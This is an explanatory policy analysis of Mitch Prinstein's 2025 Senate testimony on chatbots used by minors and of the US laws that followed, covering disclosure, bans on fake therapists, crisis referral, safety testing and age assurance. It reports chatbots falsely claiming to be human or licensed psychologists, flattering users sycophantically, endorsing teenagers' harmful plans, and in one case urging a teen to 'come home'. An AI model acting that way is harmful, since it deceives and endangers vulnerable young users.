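# Safeguards Mitch Prinstein urged for AI chatbots used by minors

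## What Prinstein asked Congress to do, and on what evidence

On September 16, 2025, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate AI chatbots, which are programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. He spoke for the American Psychological Association (APA), the professional body of US psychologists. Children and teenagers use both general-purpose and companion chatbots. People use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, for homework, advice or company. Companion chatbots are built for a continuing relationship with an invented friend, partner or fictional character.

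Prinstein was then the APA's Chief of Psychology. He is now a distinguished professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, co-directs a center there on technology and brain development, and advises the APA on science, according to the university's *Bio and CV* page. For over 25 years he has studied how teenagers' peer relationships relate to depression and self-injury. His testimony reflects this work, as much of its case against chatbots concerns the friendships they might displace.

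Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists four other witnesses, three of them parents. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said her teenage son began to harm himself after months of using bots on the companion service Character.AI. Megan Garcia's son Sewell died by suicide at 14 after long involvement with a bot on the same service. Matthew Raine's son Adam died at 16 after months of talking to ChatGPT, which his parents had thought was a study tool. A law confined to companion products would not have covered Adam's case. The fourth witness, Robbie Torney of the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, reported that Meta's chatbot offered appropriate help in only about one in five test conversations with obvious references to suicide. Hawley had invited Meta and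 other companies, but none sent a representative.

### The checklist

Prinstein's written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), sorts its recommendations into four groups. The letters are his, the numbers a convenience.

- A1. Outlaw chatbots that pose as licensed professionals (psychologists, doctors, lawyers) or produce fake credentials.
- A2. Require developers to tell users, prominently and throughout, that they are dealing with an AI system, and to disclose enough about training data for outsiders to audit bias and accuracy.
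- A3. Keep a qualified human involved where the stakes are high, particularly in health care, mental health and justice. An appendix adds protocols for handling a child's disclosure of harm.
- B1. Require age-appropriate design and independent pre-deployment testing, meaning tests for psychological and social harm before release, for any AI system that young people may access.
- B2. Make products safe by default: the strictest privacy settings from the start, limits on manipulative features meant to maximize engagement, and tools for caregivers.
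- B3. Pay for AI literacy teaching in schools.
- C1. Fund long-term research by scientists without conflicts of interest.
- C2. Give those scientists access to the company data they need.
- D1. Prohibit the sale, or unapproved commercial use, of health and personal data that AI systems collect from minors.
- D2. Create a federal right to sue over deepfakes, synthetic media that use a person's likeness without consent.
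- D3. Protect "mental privacy", meaning data from wearables and other sensors that let AI infer a person's mental or emotional state.

Prinstein pointed out a gap in A1. Most states restrict the title "psychologist", but few restrict "therapist", so a ban on posing as a *licensed* professional might not apply to a bot that calls itself a therapist. In his oral statement, he asked Congress to cover both words. B1, by contrast, is very broad. It applies to any system that young people may access, whatever its maker intended, so it covers ChatGPT as well as Character.AI.

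After the hearing, Senators Chris Coons, Cory Booker and Adam Schiff sent Prinstein written questions. His answers, *“Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots” Questions for the Record* (2025), go further than his testimony in places. Booker asked whether parental controls were enough. Prinstein thought not, because most parents have never used these products and because the problem lies in how the chatbots are designed. He wanted the law to make developers change sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with and praising its user whether or not the user deserves it. That requirement is only implicit in B2.

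In response to Schiff's questions, Prinstein described a system of usage warnings. A company could track how long, how often and at what hours a child talks to a bot. The bot could suggest a break, and a dashboard could tell parents in general terms that use had risen well above average that week. Prinstein also asked for an immediate route to human-run crisis services for users in acute crisis, and he told Booker that a qualified person should review and respond to high-risk situations. These additions are in tension with group D, because detecting that a child turns to the bot after every quarrel requires analyzing that child's conversations. A drafter who adopts the warnings has to decide what else the company may do with the data.

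Prinstein's recommendations do not include a ban on chatbot use by minors. Garcia wanted age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, and Torney asked for "no AI companions for minors". When Senator Katie Britt invited each witness to name one change, Prinstein named several: frequent reminders that AI is not human, no bots calling themselves therapists, no use or sale of children's data, and a decision on who is liable when AI causes harm. He did not propose a general rule on liability in his written checklist or at the hearing. When Booker later asked about banning forced arbitration, in which contract terms send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, Prinstein replied that the subject was outside his expertise. Doe had testified that Character.AI forced her family into arbitration under terms that capped its liability at $100.

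### What the APA's advisory contributed

Much of the checklist goes back to the American Psychological Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* (2025), a health advisory of June 2025. An expert panel wrote it, Prinstein led the work, and it has no legal force. As Kaminske, in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, summarizes it, the panel recommended regular reminders that the user is talking to a bot, age-appropriate defaults, less persuasive design, human oversight and rigorous testing. It also wanted limits on the sale of young people's data, protection of their likeness, AI literacy lessons and long-term research. The advisory addressed parents, schools and companies as well as lawmakers. The testimony recast its advice as things for Congress to require or fund, and added a long passage on chatbots inside toys for children up to six. (A second advisory, in November 2025,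 dealt with chatbots and wellness apps for mental health.)

The panel had said AI was useful for brainstorming and summarizing, and when the advisory was released, Prinstein called AI "neither inherently good nor bad", in the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025). By September the tone had hardened, and he described the advisory's central message as a warning that AI systems designed for adults are "fundamentally inappropriate for youth" and need specific safeguards.

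The advisory also uses an age range that would cause problems in a statute. The APA counts people from about 10 to 25 as adolescents, while a minor is generally anyone under 18. D1 protects minors, but B1 refers to children and adolescents, which in the APA's sense includes 24-year-olds. A bill that uses the word "adolescent" therefore needs its own definition. A cut-off at 18 is far easier to enforce, but it excludes older users whose self-control, according to Prinstein, is still maturing. The panel itself conceded that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity or psychological competence". Prinstein's two age headings, 0 to 6 and 10 to 25, also omit children aged seven to nine.

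### The argument

Prinstein's argument about teenagers starts with brain development. Brain regions that respond to social rewards, such as attention and approval from peers, mature quickly at the onset of puberty. The prefrontal cortex, which handles impulse control and long-term planning, is not fully mature until the mid-20s. For about ten years, a young person craves approval and has limited ability to resist that craving. Prinstein compares this to a car with "all gas pedal and weak brakes".

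The chatbot that enters this gap is always available and nearly always agrees. Unlike a friend, it doesn't get bored, take offense or have to go home, and its praise keeps the teenager talking.

Prinstein also argued that every hour a teenager spends with a chatbot is an hour without practice with other people. He considered the awkward parts of that practice the most important, because small quarrels and misunderstandings teach empathy, compromise and resilience, which teenagers can't learn from a chatbot that never objects. He then described a cycle in which a teenager who finds people difficult retreats to the chatbot, falls further behind in social skills, meets more rejection and retreats again.

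Prinstein gave two reasons to expect AI chatbots to be worse for minors than social media. Users often do not know they are dealing with AI, and some bots mislead them, for instance by claiming to have been called to dinner by their parents. Most parents also have no experience with these products to guide them.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the bot's agreeableness to lost practice, because that step assumes chatbot time replaces time with friends. If chatbots replace television or solitary scrolling instead, a teenager loses little practice, and the cycle has no obvious way to start.

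### How well the evidence holds

Prinstein's strongest evidence was developmental research. He cited published work on the teenage brain's sensitivity to social evaluation and decades of studies on peer relations, a field in which he is a leading figure. In writing, he said that social success in adolescence is "associated with" better health, higher pay and longer life, and his footnote for that list cites his own popular book. At the hearing he went further, saying that failure to develop social skills "leads to" lifelong problems and early death. None of this research was about chatbots. Prinstein inferred that it applied to them, and he told Schiff that his expectations for adulthood were "theory-based predictions" that still needed hard evidence.

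Prinstein told senators that almost half of young children interact with AI daily. His written testimony shows that this figure refers to voice assistants, the kind of software that plays a song on request, so it doesn't measure how many toddlers own toys with built-in chatbots.

Prinstein wrote that cross-sectional research with adolescents "consistently" links AI companionship to greater loneliness and worse mental health. A cross-sectional study questions people at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether bots make teenagers lonelier, lonely teenagers seek out bots, or both. His footnote cites only one unpublished manuscript, whose title refers to young adults. The APA's definition of adolescents includes some young adults, but a senator who hears "adolescents" will picture a 14-year-old. For adults, Prinstein reported mixed results, with some relief in the short term and more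 loneliness over time.

He also wrote that companion apps make up over 40% of the AI apps children use. That figure came from another unpublished manuscript, which has since appeared in a medical journal as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses data from Aura, a parental monitoring app, on 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. Seven of the 17 AI apps used by at least ten of the children were companion products, so the figure (41%) is a share of the apps, not of the children's use. Among the children who used any AI app, 78.8% used ChatGPT and 8.3% used PolyBuzz, the most popular companion app. The user counts for all seven companion apps add up to 423, so at most about a fifth of the 2,072 children who used AI apps had opened one. Britt brought up the 40% figure at the hearing,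 and nobody explained what it measured.

In the same data, the median young user spent about 11 seconds a day on AI apps, the mean was 2.37 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours. Chatbots displaced almost nothing for a typical teenager in this sample, which weakens the argument. Prinstein's concern applies to a small group of heavy users, and safeguards that respond to long sessions would reach them more directly than rules for everyone.

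These are probably underestimates. The study relied mainly on typing, left out web browsers and voice, and covered families who had bought a monitoring app. The data are also more than a year and a half old. Five of the eight authors worked for Aura, and Maheux had funding from the foundation that supports the center Prinstein co-directs. These ties fit poorly with the demand in C1 for scientists without conflicts of interest. Prinstein's figures on how many children use AI are better supported. He said that over half of teenagers and 10 to 20% of children under 13 use it. Maheux and colleagues found that 45% of those aged 13 to 17 did, as did about 20% of those aged 10 to 12 and 9% of those aged 8 and 9.

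One of Prinstein's claims should stay out of any bill's findings until someone supports it with evidence. He wrote, in bold type, that emerging research suggests children and adolescents are more likely to trust information from AI than from their own parents and teachers, and more likely to confide in AI than in trusted adults. At the hearing he said that "science reveals" the first of these tendencies. The footnote cites two works. Judging by their titles, one is a study of social media use and mental health and the other is guidance for parents and early childhood educators, so neither appears to study whom teenagers trust. The advisory makes the more modest claim that adolescents question a bot's accuracy and intent less than adults do. That claim doesn't compare teenagers' trust in chatbots with their trust in parents or teachers.

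Some of the remaining evidence is anecdotal, as Prinstein acknowledged. He had seen no epidemiological data on how many young people use chatbots as therapists, and relied on college students who told him that almost everyone they knew did something similar. The Character.AI message he quoted, in which a bot seemed to sympathize with a child who kills his parents, came from press coverage of a lawsuit. Such cases show that a product can fail terribly but not how often it does, though a legislator may reasonably decide that a few deaths are enough reason to act.

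Prinstein knew that the direct evidence was thin, and he warned in a footnote that several of his sources were preprints or preliminary data. He argued that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act" because psychologists already know enough about development to identify the urgent risks. The next year, *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), a medical viewpoint article, still found "little to no empirical evidence" on how generative AI affects teenagers' health.

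His answer supports some items better than others. A ban on fake licenses doesn't depend on a theory of the teenage brain, since deceiving patients is wrong at any age. Testing before release and access for researchers would produce some of the missing evidence. Limits on agreeable design are harder to defend this way, because the case for them depends on the displacement and the cycle of retreat, which nobody has yet tracked in teenagers over time. A legislature could still adopt these limits as a precaution, preferably with a date for review once the research in group C has produced results.

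## Disclosure, false claims to be a therapist, and referral in a crisis

Three of Prinstein's requests would have chatbots tell young users that they are talking to a machine, that it is not a licensed professional, and where to find human help in a crisis. Legislators took up these requirements early because a notice is easy to add and check. New York passed its version in May 2025, four months before he testified.

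### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Prinstein wanted developers to disclose this "clearly, conspicuously, and persistently". "Clearly" and "conspicuously" are familiar from consumer law, but "persistently" is harder to turn into a rule. He gave no interval, so a drafter has to decide which users get the notice, what triggers it and how often it repeats.

New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires operators to tell every user of an AI companion, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The operator doesn't need to know the user's age, and nobody has to show that the user was confused. The law took effect on November 5, 2025. Only the attorney general can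 seek penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. These can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, is more limited. It generally requires an operator to tell users that a chatbot is an AI only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it human. If the operator *knows* that a user is a minor, it must disclose this in any case. It must also remind the minor to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours in a continuing interaction. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

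Operators can dispute whether either condition applies. In Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), advocates complained that companies could easily say they did not know who was a minor, and that the "reasonable person" test invited disputes. The law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the statute doesn't explain how to apply the test, and suggests that companies disclose anyway because users might sue. The threat of lawsuits may therefore lead companies to give more notices than the statute requires.

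SB 243 is better on scope. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, which probably includes ChatGPT. Its exemption for productivity and customer service covers only bots used solely for those purposes. For a drafter with Adam Raine's case in mind, a definition based on capabilities is better than one based on how a company markets its product.

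The three-hour interval is the weak point. Take a 14-year-old who talks to a companion bot for 90 minutes after school and another 90 minutes at night, or 21 hours a week. The law firm ZwillGen reads California's reminder as due after three hours of continuous use, and on that reading she never sees one, because the clock restarts with each session. She gets only the general disclosure to known minors. The statute sets no time or frequency for it, so a line at sign-up may be enough. In New York she sees one notice a day, at the start of her first session. An earlier draft of SB 243, which a California State Assembly analysis describes, would have given her two, because it required a notice at the start of every interaction. (The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, went further in its 2025 text, with a notice every 30 minutes.)

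Judging by the monitoring data from Maheux and colleagues, few teenagers come near three hours of use. A notice at the start of each session, or one based on the day's total use, would reach far more of them.

On September 10, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors and replaces them from July 1, 2027. The new text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a notice in language suited to a child that recurs "periodically during extended interactions", but again sets no interval. Two other provisions matter more for the girl in the example. An operator must determine a user's age or else give everyone the children's protections, so it can no longer avoid those duties by not knowing that a user is a minor. Sessions are also limited to one hour by default, and only a parent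 can change the limit, so her conversations would end before the 90 minutes were up.

SB 243 may require no reminders for minors in the first half of 2027. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the new duties begin. Another law could preserve the old duties. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, mention a second new law that amends SB 243, and the California Legislature's text of a related bill, SB 300, keeps the three-hour reminder.

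All these rules depend on reminders having some effect. Prinstein wrote that disclosure helps users "maintain critical distance", but he cited no trial, and the experimental evidence isn't encouraging. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (Ho, Hancock and Miner, 2018), people chatted online with a partner they believed to be either a person or a chatbot, though a person wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to a chatbot benefited as much from discussing their feelings, and felt as warmly toward their partner, as those who thought it was a person. If that holds for companion bots, users can become attached to one even when they know it is software.

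*Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, 2026) argues that such reminders could do harm. People who seek out a companion bot usually know what it is, and an isolated user may feel worse when reminded that their only confidant isn't human. This argument is based on earlier research rather than a trial, and neither work tested periodic reminders on teenagers. It also applies less to toddlers, who may believe a talking toy is a living friend. For them, Prinstein's appendix recommends disclosure to help caregivers deal with the confusion.

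There is a better case for stopping bots from making false claims about themselves. A banner that reads "This is AI" does little good if the bot then says its parents are calling it to dinner, as in Prinstein's example. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent a companion bot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion, a rule worth having even if reminders turn out to be useless.

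### Posing as a therapist

Prinstein's main example of a chatbot posing as a licensed professional was an entertainment bot on Character.AI that presented itself as a "psychologist" and had held millions of chats with users seeking support. In his next sentence, he quoted the message about a child who kills his parents, but he attributed it only to "a Character.ai chatbot", so it may not have come from the "psychologist" bot.

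The APA had already written to the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, in December 2024, and according to Prinstein it asked both the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission to investigate. Early in 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Evans, presented the problem to an FTC panel. He cited lawsuits over two teenagers who had consulted "psychologists" on Character.AI, as Barry (2025) reported in *Human Therapists Prepare for Battle Against A.I. Pretenders*. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices without a new law. But it chooses its cases, usually after someone has been hurt, and it has less basis for acting against a bot that never claims a license.

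A statute limited to licensed titles has the same weakness because, as Prinstein had noted, it may miss a bot that calls itself a "therapist". In its November 2025 advisory on chatbots and wellness apps, the APA warned people not to use such products in place of a qualified professional, but it again asked lawmakers for a ban that covers only posing as a *licensed* one. State legislatures have tried several broader rules.

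| What the law restricts | Law | Status, December 2026 | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that imply a license | California AB 489 | In force since January 2026 | A "therapist" that claims no license |
| Offering a companion chatbot as therapy | California SB 903 | Vetoed September 30, 2026 | Therapy under another name |
| Therapy not conducted by a licensed person | Illinois's 2025 act | In force since August 2025 | Self-help that drifts into treatment |
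| Diagnosing or treating a child | California SB 1119 | Starts July 1, 2027 | Advice that stops short of "treating" |

AB 489 applies to companies that develop or deploy an AI system. The system's advertising and functions may not use terms that imply a health care license or suggest that a licensed human is providing the care. Covering deployers matters for Character.AI, because users write many of its characters and the company could otherwise blame the user who typed "psychologist". The law doesn't seem to have ended such claims. In April 2026, the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) still recorded concerns about chatbots claiming to be licensed doctors and psychologists, "despite recent legislation".

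Illinois law prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban applies whatever title a chatbot uses, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. However, the law exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and the operator of a general-purpose chatbot can plausibly argue that it provides only such materials.

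California's SB 903 took its title from the Illinois act and was at first similar to it. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026) describes the April version, which barred psychotherapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducted it. According to Tobey and colleagues, the ban in the version that passed covered psychotherapy services "through the use of companion chatbots", including claims that the bot "is a therapist or provides therapy". That wording would have closed the gap in Prinstein's proposal.

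The bill would also have required a licensed professional to review and approve the use of AI for therapeutic decisions, for detecting mental states, and for triage or screening. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that software could score a mental health questionnaire, for example, but interpreting the result required professional judgment. Telehealth firms had the most to lose from this requirement, since an online clinic that sorts new patients by software would have needed a professional to check the results.

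The case for the bill rested partly on a shortage of therapists. Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from the bill's author, noted that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers, and that more people were turning to chatbots. The shortage is also an argument against the review requirement, because each review takes time that a professional could spend with patients. Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk* lists the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists among the co-sponsors. Their members compete with chatbots for clients, so although they may well be right about the danger, a legislator should also want evidence from others. The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's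 *CA SB903* (2026), but Newsom vetoed it.

He did sign AB 1979, which bars health care providers from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that require a license, but it doesn't cover companion apps that no provider runs. For minors, SB 1119 restores much of what was lost in the veto. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion bots from trying to diagnose or treat a child's physical, mental or behavioral health, except for bots built for that purpose and regulated as medical devices. A bot that says "I'm not a therapist" and then takes a depressed 15-year-old through a course of treatment would probably comply with AB 489 but violate SB 1119.

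But SB 1119 doesn't define "treat". Tips on sleeping before an exam are surely not treatment, and a weekly program of exercises for panic attacks probably is. Much of what teenagers ask for falls between these examples, and a cautious company might refuse all of it. A drafter could reduce that risk by listing what is still allowed, as SB 1119 does for information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

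### Referral in a crisis

In The Public's Radio's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*, Megan Garcia said the bot her son had used never told him that it was AI or that he should get help from a human. She said the platform had no way to notify an adult.

A crisis safeguard has up to three stages. First, software must detect that a user may be in danger. The bot then shows a message with a hotline number. In the most serious cases, the company connects the user to a person, has trained staff review the conversation, or alerts a parent.

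Prinstein's requests grew more specific after the hearing. The "protocols for handling disclosures of harm" in his testimony's appendix concern young children who tell an AI toy that an adult is mistreating them. He asked for immediate links to crisis services and human review of high-risk situations only in his written answers. A drafter should treat these as separate duties, because links cost almost nothing, while human review requires staff at all hours.

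SB 243 deals with the first two stages. Operators may not let a companion bot talk to users without a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. This duty applies whether or not the operator knows the user's age. New York's law also requires detection and referral. From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued, using "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. ZwillGen takes this to mean that simple keyword filtering won't be enough. Such a filter would flag "this homework makes me want to die" but miss "come home," and Garcia said the bot urged her son to come home to it on his last night.

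The reported totals will be hard to interpret. A company with many referrals may have good detection, troubled users or an oversensitive filter.

SB 1119 adds an escalation requirement for children. Once a chatbot operator determines that a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, it must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child streamlined access to 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute lets them offer the hotline instead. An operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

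The California Legislature's *SB 1119* analysis describes a stricter earlier version, which required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk. The final text improves on it in one respect, by excusing the operator from telling a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. Neither SB 243 nor SB 1119 requires a human to review the conversation. Their crisis duties also center on suicide and self-harm, so neither requires a response when a child reports abuse, as in the case in Prinstein's appendix. Such a child needs a child protection service more than a suicide hotline, and an automatic message to the parents could reach the abuser.

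Tests in 2025 showed why legislators wanted more than voluntary measures. At the hearing, Torney had described a test of Meta's bot. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested 10 chatbots with three fictional teenagers. Each teenager proposed two harmful ideas, such as dropping out of school, avoiding all human contact for a month or pursuing a relationship with an older teacher. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%), and none opposed all six. Clark chose the bots himself, and his scenarios test whether a bot resists a bad plan more than whether it refers a suicidal user to help.

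McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions the clinicians rated as highest risk. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between levels of risk in the middle range, and Gemini was much less likely than the others to answer at all. The questions were single messages with no stated age, so the study gives little evidence of how chatbots respond to a teenager whose mood worsens over weeks. Companies have replaced the models tested in both studies, so the percentages don't show how often today's products fail.

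Even with better detection, a service has to choose between missing more cases and raising more false alarms. Suppose it has a million young users, of whom 1,000 are in real danger in a given week. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will find 900, miss 100 and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alerts are correct. With a stricter detector that catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1%, about 41% of alerts are correct, but 300 children are missed. These accuracy figures are invented, but any rare condition produces the same pattern. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each alert from the more sensitive detector, they would need about 1,800 hours a week, or some 45 full-time staff, which a large company can afford but a small one probably can't.

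The right threshold depends on what an alert does. An unnecessary hotline message is a minor annoyance, though teenagers may learn to avoid mentioning sadness if the message appears every time they do. A mistaken message to a parent can expose a secret and end a child's willingness to confide in anyone. Every detection method also reduces privacy, because it scans conversations for distress. A statute should therefore set a low threshold for showing the hotline and a higher one for contacting a parent, as SB 1119 does. A human reviewer is most useful for cases between the two thresholds, where a few minutes of reading could prevent many of the mistaken messages to parents.

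## Age-appropriate design, safety testing and bans for minors

Prinstein's second group of recommendations would change the chatbot itself, unlike notices and hotlines. Developers would have independent testers look for psychological and social harm before release. They would also turn on the strictest privacy settings by default, limit the features that keep users talking, and give parents simple controls.

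### Testing before release

Prinstein wanted "rigorous, independent, pre-deployment testing", but he did not specify who would do it, what they would measure or which result would block a release, so anyone drafting a testing requirement has little to copy. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science (JCOTS), found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing.

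A tester chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. A public agency would be more independent, but it would need staff who understand both software and children. Nonprofits already run their own tests, at some legal risk. In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told senators that platforms' terms of service create "significant legal uncertainty" for this work. A legislature could remove much of that risk at little expense by protecting good-faith testers from claims that they broke the terms.

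Testers and companies also disagree about what to measure. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* describes tests of Google's AI search features between May 19 and July 1, 2026, on accounts set up as children's. The group judged the risk to children unacceptable. Google told PBS News that the queries were "ambiguous and contrived" and did not reflect how people use Search. There is no official standard to settle the disagreement, and Google had already released the features, so the finding did not prevent their release.

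The harms that worry Prinstein most, such as poor social skills in adulthood, take years to appear, so testers can't measure them before a chatbot is released, but they can check how it behaves. One model is Clark's study, which counted how often chatbots endorsed fictional teenagers' harmful proposals. Another test could record whether a chatbot pleads with a user who tries to say goodnight. Prinstein suggested an experiment to senators that would measure effects closer to the harms he fears. Adolescents would work through a disagreement with either a person or an agreeable chatbot, and researchers would then measure their problem-solving and emotional control. He meant it as research, and using it as a release test would require minors to use a product that nobody had yet cleared for them.

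Safety tests also need a pass mark. Utah's HB 452 requires developers of mental health chatbots to test that the bot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, an August 2026 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. That comparison works because a therapist is the obvious alternative. The alternative to a companion bot might be a friend, a video game or nothing at all, and a bot could pass when compared with one of these and fail when compared with another.

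Companies keep changing their models, so a safety test result may mean little within months. California's SB 1119 and a related bill, AB 2023, provide for annual audits. These would catch later changes, but a child could use a faulty product for most of a year before the next audit. A law that follows Prinstein's recommendations needs to require a test before launch and define which updates require a new one.

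### Which products to cover

A law limited to companion chatbots would miss cases like Adam Raine's, but it would have covered Character.AI, which Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana started using at 13. According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), the service's bots drew Juliana into sexual conversations she had not asked for, and she died by suicide in November 2023.

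NPR reported that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many state chatbot bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. Bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely follow California's SB 243, which has a fairly broad definition, but exemptions can exclude chatbots that such a definition would cover. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that all but Georgia's in a group of similar state bills had an exemption for "web applications" that could release Google and Meta from the rules. Anyone judging a bill should therefore read its exemptions before its definition and check whether any of them would apply to ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta's assistant.

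JCOTS rejected the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots as a basis for policy. Both kinds of product can pose the same risks, which come from the underlying language models and from design features such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations. ITIF takes the opposite view. It warns that broad definitions burden retail and customer service bots, where emotional dependence is unlikely, and criticizes the original CHAT Act of 2025 for language that would cover even Siri.

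The GUARD Act tries to separate companions from other chatbots by how they behave. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), as the Judiciary Committee reported it on May 11, 2026, requires a companion to simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. The chatbot must also do at least one of three things: show lasting affection, engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", or keep up a persona while presenting itself as a character, a sentient being or a social entity. A general-purpose chatbot might meet this definition when it consoles a teenager after a breakup but would not when it helps her with algebra, so a company can't easily tell in advance which of its products the ban covers. The Record reported that civil liberties groups and privacy advocates criticized the bill's broad language,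 saying it could keep children from using chatbots for homework help or customer service.

The bill would also fine anyone up to $250,000 per offense for offering any chatbot, companion or not, while knowing or recklessly ignoring that it induces minors to kill themselves. Its definition of a chatbot excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and can't discuss topics beyond a narrow purpose. This exemption addresses much of ITIF's concern about customer service because it depends on what the software can do. A store's assistant that will also discuss a shopper's loneliness would not be exempt, and it probably should not be.

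The broad scope is better for testing, protective defaults and limits on sycophancy, because the reasons for them apply however a company markets its product, but a ban needs a narrower scope.

### How to establish a user's age

Age assurance means finding out how old a user is, with methods ranging from a typed birthdate to an identity check. Asking for a birthdate barely intrudes on privacy, but it stops only children who answer truthfully. Many children under 13 use generative AI even though, as Prinstein noted, the platforms are supposed to exclude them.

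Most users have to do less when a service estimates their age. According to ITIF, ChatGPT predicts age from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. An adult wrongly placed in the under-18 version must take a selfie to get out, while a teenager mistaken for an adult has no such reason to correct the error. ITIF also cites a "positive rate" of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds at Yoti, a company that estimates age from faces. If this means that Yoti recognizes 99.3% of them as minors, 700 in every 100,000 would still pass as adults. The figure doesn't cover adults mistaken for minors. If the software mistook a hypothetical 5% of a million adults for minors, 50,000 people would have to prove their age.

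Identity checks are more accurate but expose more personal information, because they tie a real name to a service where people discuss their health and their marriages. Some adults also have no government ID. The GUARD Act would freeze every existing companion account on the day it took effect, until the user proved they were an adult, and would require repeat checks later. Companies could rely on a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system that had already seen the user's ID. They could collect only the data they needed and could not sell or share it. The reported version of the bill requires these checks only for companions. Medill (2026) and K-12 Dive wrote that it would require them for all chatbots, which was true of the 2025 text.

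ITIF prefers a "child flag" that a parent would set once on a child's device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag. Adults would not have to prove their age, but apps would treat a child whose parents never set the flag as an adult, and those children may be the least supervised.

SB 1119 avoids the problem by letting an operator skip the age check and protect everyone as a child. That is tolerable when treating an adult as a child only means limiting them to one-hour sessions. Under a ban, misjudging a user's age either locks an adult out or gives a child the full adult product. Stricter rules for minors therefore require more accurate age checks, which are usually more intrusive.

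### What the bills would do

The main bills combine these choices differently.

| Bill | Products covered | Main rules | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (US Senate) | Companions | Ban for minors; age check for every user | Cleared committee April 30, 2026; reported to the Senate May 11 |
| CHATBOT Act (US Senate) | Chatbots | Family accounts for children under 13; parents control time limits, privacy, rewards and notifications | Introduced April 2026 |
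| SAFE KIDS Act (US Senate) | Chatbots | Federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced June 2026 |
| CHAT Act 2.0, the Kim–Husted bill (US Senate) | Chatbots, in tiers | Self-reported age; protective settings; no romantic interaction with children | Introduced July 2026 |
| KIDS Act (US House) | Chatbots, with an exemption for retail sites | Crisis referral; public education | Passed the House June 29, 2026 |
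| New York S 9051 | Chatbots | Ban on "unsafe features", including sycophancy | Still a proposal in August 2026 |
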